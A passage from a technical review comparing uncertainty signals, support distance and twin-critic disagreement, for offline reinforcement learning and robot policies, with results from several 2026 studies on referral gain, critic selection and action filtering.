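*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) addresses this issue for critics that score a language model's attempts at problems. It reports the usual AUROC over all attempts and a second AUROC that is calculated separately for each problem and then averaged. A critic that only detects which problems are difficult does well on the first and no better than chance on the second. The equivalent for a simulated robot is to run rollouts for several actions from the same state and check whether the signal is higher for the actions that turn out worse.

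The signal's use determines which of the two abilities matters. A signal that identifies hard states can help a hand-over rule, even if it rates all actions in a state as equally doubtful. A filter that chooses among candidate actions needs a signal that differs between actions in the same state, and so does a penalty meant to steer the policy away from particular actions.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compared a distance-based score with disagreement and examined both abilities. These policies turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Unlike offline reinforcement learning policies, they learn by imitating demonstrations and have no critics, so the disagreement is between two policies rather than two value estimates.

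The distance-based score is the variance of a Gaussian process on the policy's own internal features. Ignoring a small correction for noise, it is 0 at a training observation and close to 1 far from all of them. With a single training observation, the score is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²), where r is the distance to that observation and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades, so it is 0.63 at r = ℓ.

Keller and colleagues ranked the scores by referral gain. They handed the highest-scoring starting situations to a stronger policy, a stand-in for human help, and measured how much more often it succeeded than the original policy. A score can predict failure well without producing a high referral gain. For example, a perfect predictor of failure would rank a situation where both policies fail 60% of the time above one where the original policy fails 40% of the time and the stronger one fails 10%. Yet referring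 the first situation gains nothing, while referring the second raises the success rate by 30 percentage points.

On a standard set of ten household tasks, the distance-based scores matched or exceeded the two-policy disagreement scores in referral gain and ran up to about 50 times as fast. But Keller and colleagues found that a score could do well there mainly by recognizing which tasks the training demonstrations covered poorly. Random variation between attempts made it hard to judge how well a score ranked situations within a task, so they altered the images, instructions or robot states in a controlled way. In this test, distance in features close to the policy's action output gave better referrals within a task than disagreement did. However, the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alterations, so the test favoured scores that detect them.

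The experiment shows that distance can sometimes replace disagreement between policies. It doesn't show what either signal adds to the other, or to a simple measure such as time. The gain in speed would also matter less for twin critics, because most actor-critic programs train them anyway.

### Choosing critics and actions from recorded data

Ankile and colleagues' robots sample several short action sequences from an imitation policy and carry out the one with the highest critic value. To choose which version of the critic to use before testing on the robot, the team used recorded episodes to check how well the critics' values separated successful from failed episodes, how much the values varied between candidate actions, and how well a separately trained critic predicted success.

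Which version of a critic looked better depended on the check. On the pen task, extending one critic's training from 150,000 to 475,000 updates raised the average value it gave to the start of 23 successful episodes from 0.004 to 0.082, an apparent improvement. But the AUROC of its highest candidate value for predicting success fell from 0.596 to 0.514. The interval for that change included zero (−0.254 to 0.085), so 50 episodes could not show whether the critic had become worse. An earlier critic had an AUROC of 1.000 on its own training episodes but 0.897 and 0.862 on two sets of new episodes.

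Estimating the performance of whole policies from the log worked little better. Over 16 earlier policies, the estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with actual success on the robot. Within the three families of methods, the correlations were −0.37, 0.43 and 1.00, but the 1.00 came from only four policies. For the final choice on a task with a nut and a peg, the estimates for the different critics ranged only from 0.487 to 0.503. The team tested three critics on the robot, and each succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts. The 95% interval for each success rate is about 58% to 83%, so the critics may still differ.

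Ankile and colleagues warn that a critic could improve its score on these offline checks just by telling easy states from hard ones. The robot carried out only one of the candidate actions at each step, so the log had no record of whether another would have done better. The team eventually used the checks to spot deteriorating critics and measured performance on the robot. The checks relied on values rather than support distance or twin-critic disagreement, so the result isn't direct evidence against either signal. But it suggests that a small advantage in an offline test may not help with close decisions.

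Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how well critic values rank familiar actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 30 simulated goal-reaching tasks. Using the IQL critic to choose among an imitation policy's proposals gave an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 47.9% for an actor trained with the critic's guidance.

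By contrast, choosing among a policy's proposals by critic value did harm in *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm had to recover from its own mistakes, and an imitation policy trained on human corrections proposed 32 action sequences at a time. Each proposal was scored by the lower of two critics' values. The arm recovered in 52.1% of attempts when it carried out the first proposal, but in only 40.7% when it carried out the highest-scoring one. Using the lower value penalises disagreement between the critics, but this did not prevent the loss. There was no version that used the mean instead, so the penalty's own effect remains unknown.

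The effect of choosing by value varied widely between tasks. It raised recovery from 43.1% to 73.6% on a task that involved moving a black book to the back of a caddy, but lowered it from 29.2% to 8.3% on a task with a red mug and a yellow book. The critic's training data may partly explain this, because only 1.5% of its action sequences came from periods when the robot's own failures began. Ankile and colleagues found that choosing by value helped only in later rounds, after the robot had recorded more of its own attempts. How much a signal adds will therefore depend on how good the baseline's critic already is.

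### When better support does not mean more success

A support measure can correctly identify unfamiliar actions and still predict performance poorly. Lin and colleagues showed this on a task in which a simulated robot arm handles two cubes. They varied α, the weight of the penalty that conservative Q-learning (CQL) places on unsupported actions. To measure support, they fitted a reference region meant to contain 95% of an imitation policy's actions and counted how often the CQL policy's actions fell outside it.

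The fewest actions fell outside the support at α = 2, but success was highest at α = 10, so tuning α by support alone would have given too small a value. At weights above 10, success declined and support did not improve. Lin and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty lowers all values and makes the critic worse at distinguishing between actions. They tried only selected values of α on this one task, so the gap between the two best settings may differ on other tasks.

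They also found that about 7% of the imitation policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 17% for a version of TD3 and 31% for a method that copies logged actions in proportion to their estimated advantage. For the latter two methods, the critics tended to give higher values to actions outside the region. An unusually high value was therefore a sign of poor support, so a baseline that includes the value would already capture some of what a support measure could add.

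### Varying support and disagreement separately

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, built a method that makes it easy to test a support measure and a disagreement penalty separately. GEM proposes a set of candidate actions and gives each the score

mean − λ × standard deviation + w × z

The mean and standard deviation come from an ensemble of critics. The last term, z, is the action's log behaviour likelihood, standardised across the candidates. A user can change λ and w without retraining any network, and setting either to zero removes the corresponding part.

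Applying the score to the four-action example shows why such a test should include all four combinations. Suppose the behaviour model gives log densities of 1.4 for A, −0.2 for D and −3 for B and C. The likelihood terms are then 1.38 for A, 0.53 for D and −0.95 for B and C.

| Disagreement weight λ | Likelihood weight w | Action chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | D | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | B | 3 |
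| 0 | 1 | D | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | A | 5 |

Adding disagreement alone makes the choice worse, because it favours B. When the score already includes likelihood, adding disagreement changes the choice from D to A, which has the same value. An experiment that added the two in only one order would not show that the effect of disagreement depends on whether likelihood is already included.

GEM compares likelihoods only within the current set of candidates, so it discards information about the state. Log likelihoods of −1, −2 and −3 give the same three z values as −101, −102 and −103, although all the actions in the second set are extremely unusual. This does no harm when the program has to pick one of the candidates, but a hand-over rule would need the original likelihoods, or a separate state distance, to detect that none of the candidates is familiar.

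GEM, which uses explicit support control, did not outperform the strongest ensemble methods on HalfCheetah in the published comparison. It scored 54.4, 49.6 and 101.0 on three logs, while EDAC, which penalizes disagreement but has no likelihood term, scored 67.7, 62.1 and 104.8. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood term.

The sepsis experiment by Pei and colleagues is the closest published test of what twin-critic disagreement adds, because it introduced the system's components one at a time. Training the smaller language model to imitate clinicians raised the fitted Q estimate from 0.308 to 0.583. Choosing treatments by critic value then added 0.095, and the disagreement filter added only 0.007. The filter may have added so little because the imitation model had already limited the candidates mostly to treatments that clinicians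 commonly give. The experiment estimated the value of whole policies, not how well the filter predicts errors, and it did not include support distance.

### When each signal should add most

The table lists the conditions that favour each signal. "Partly tested" means that an experiment is relevant to the condition, but no experiment measured whether the signal adds anything to the five simpler measures.

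| Signal | Should add most when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Support distance | both critics make the same mistake, as at B | inferred |
| Support distance | no reliable model of the behaviour policy is available | inferred |
| Support distance | the features reflect what matters for the action | partly tested, by Keller and colleagues on policies without critics |
| Twin-critic disagreement | similar records had conflicting outcomes, as at D | inferred |
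| Twin-critic disagreement | no imitation model has already screened the actions | partly tested, since Pei and colleagues found little gain after screening |
| Twin-critic disagreement | rewards are distant and each critic has its own targets | partly tested, in the maze experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues, which measured returns |
| Twin-critic disagreement | two actions have nearly equal estimated values | inferred |

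Support distance would probably add little to a good behaviour model, which also assigns low likelihood to unusual actions. Distance may still help where such a model fails, for example by assigning high likelihood to actions in the empty space between two clusters. Critic disagreement should overlap less with likelihood because it also depends on recorded outcomes, but it overlaps with estimated value when the critics differ most on the highest-valued actions.

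How much each signal adds to the other depends on the correlation between them. Qiao and colleagues found correlations with next-state errors of 0.63 for distance and 0.70 for ensemble disagreement. If the correlation between the two signals were 0.9, distance would add nothing under the formula above, because 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. If it were 0.5, adding distance would raise the explained share of the variance from 0.49 to about 0.59. Both signals were available for the same simulated steps, so their correlation could be calculated without running new episodes.
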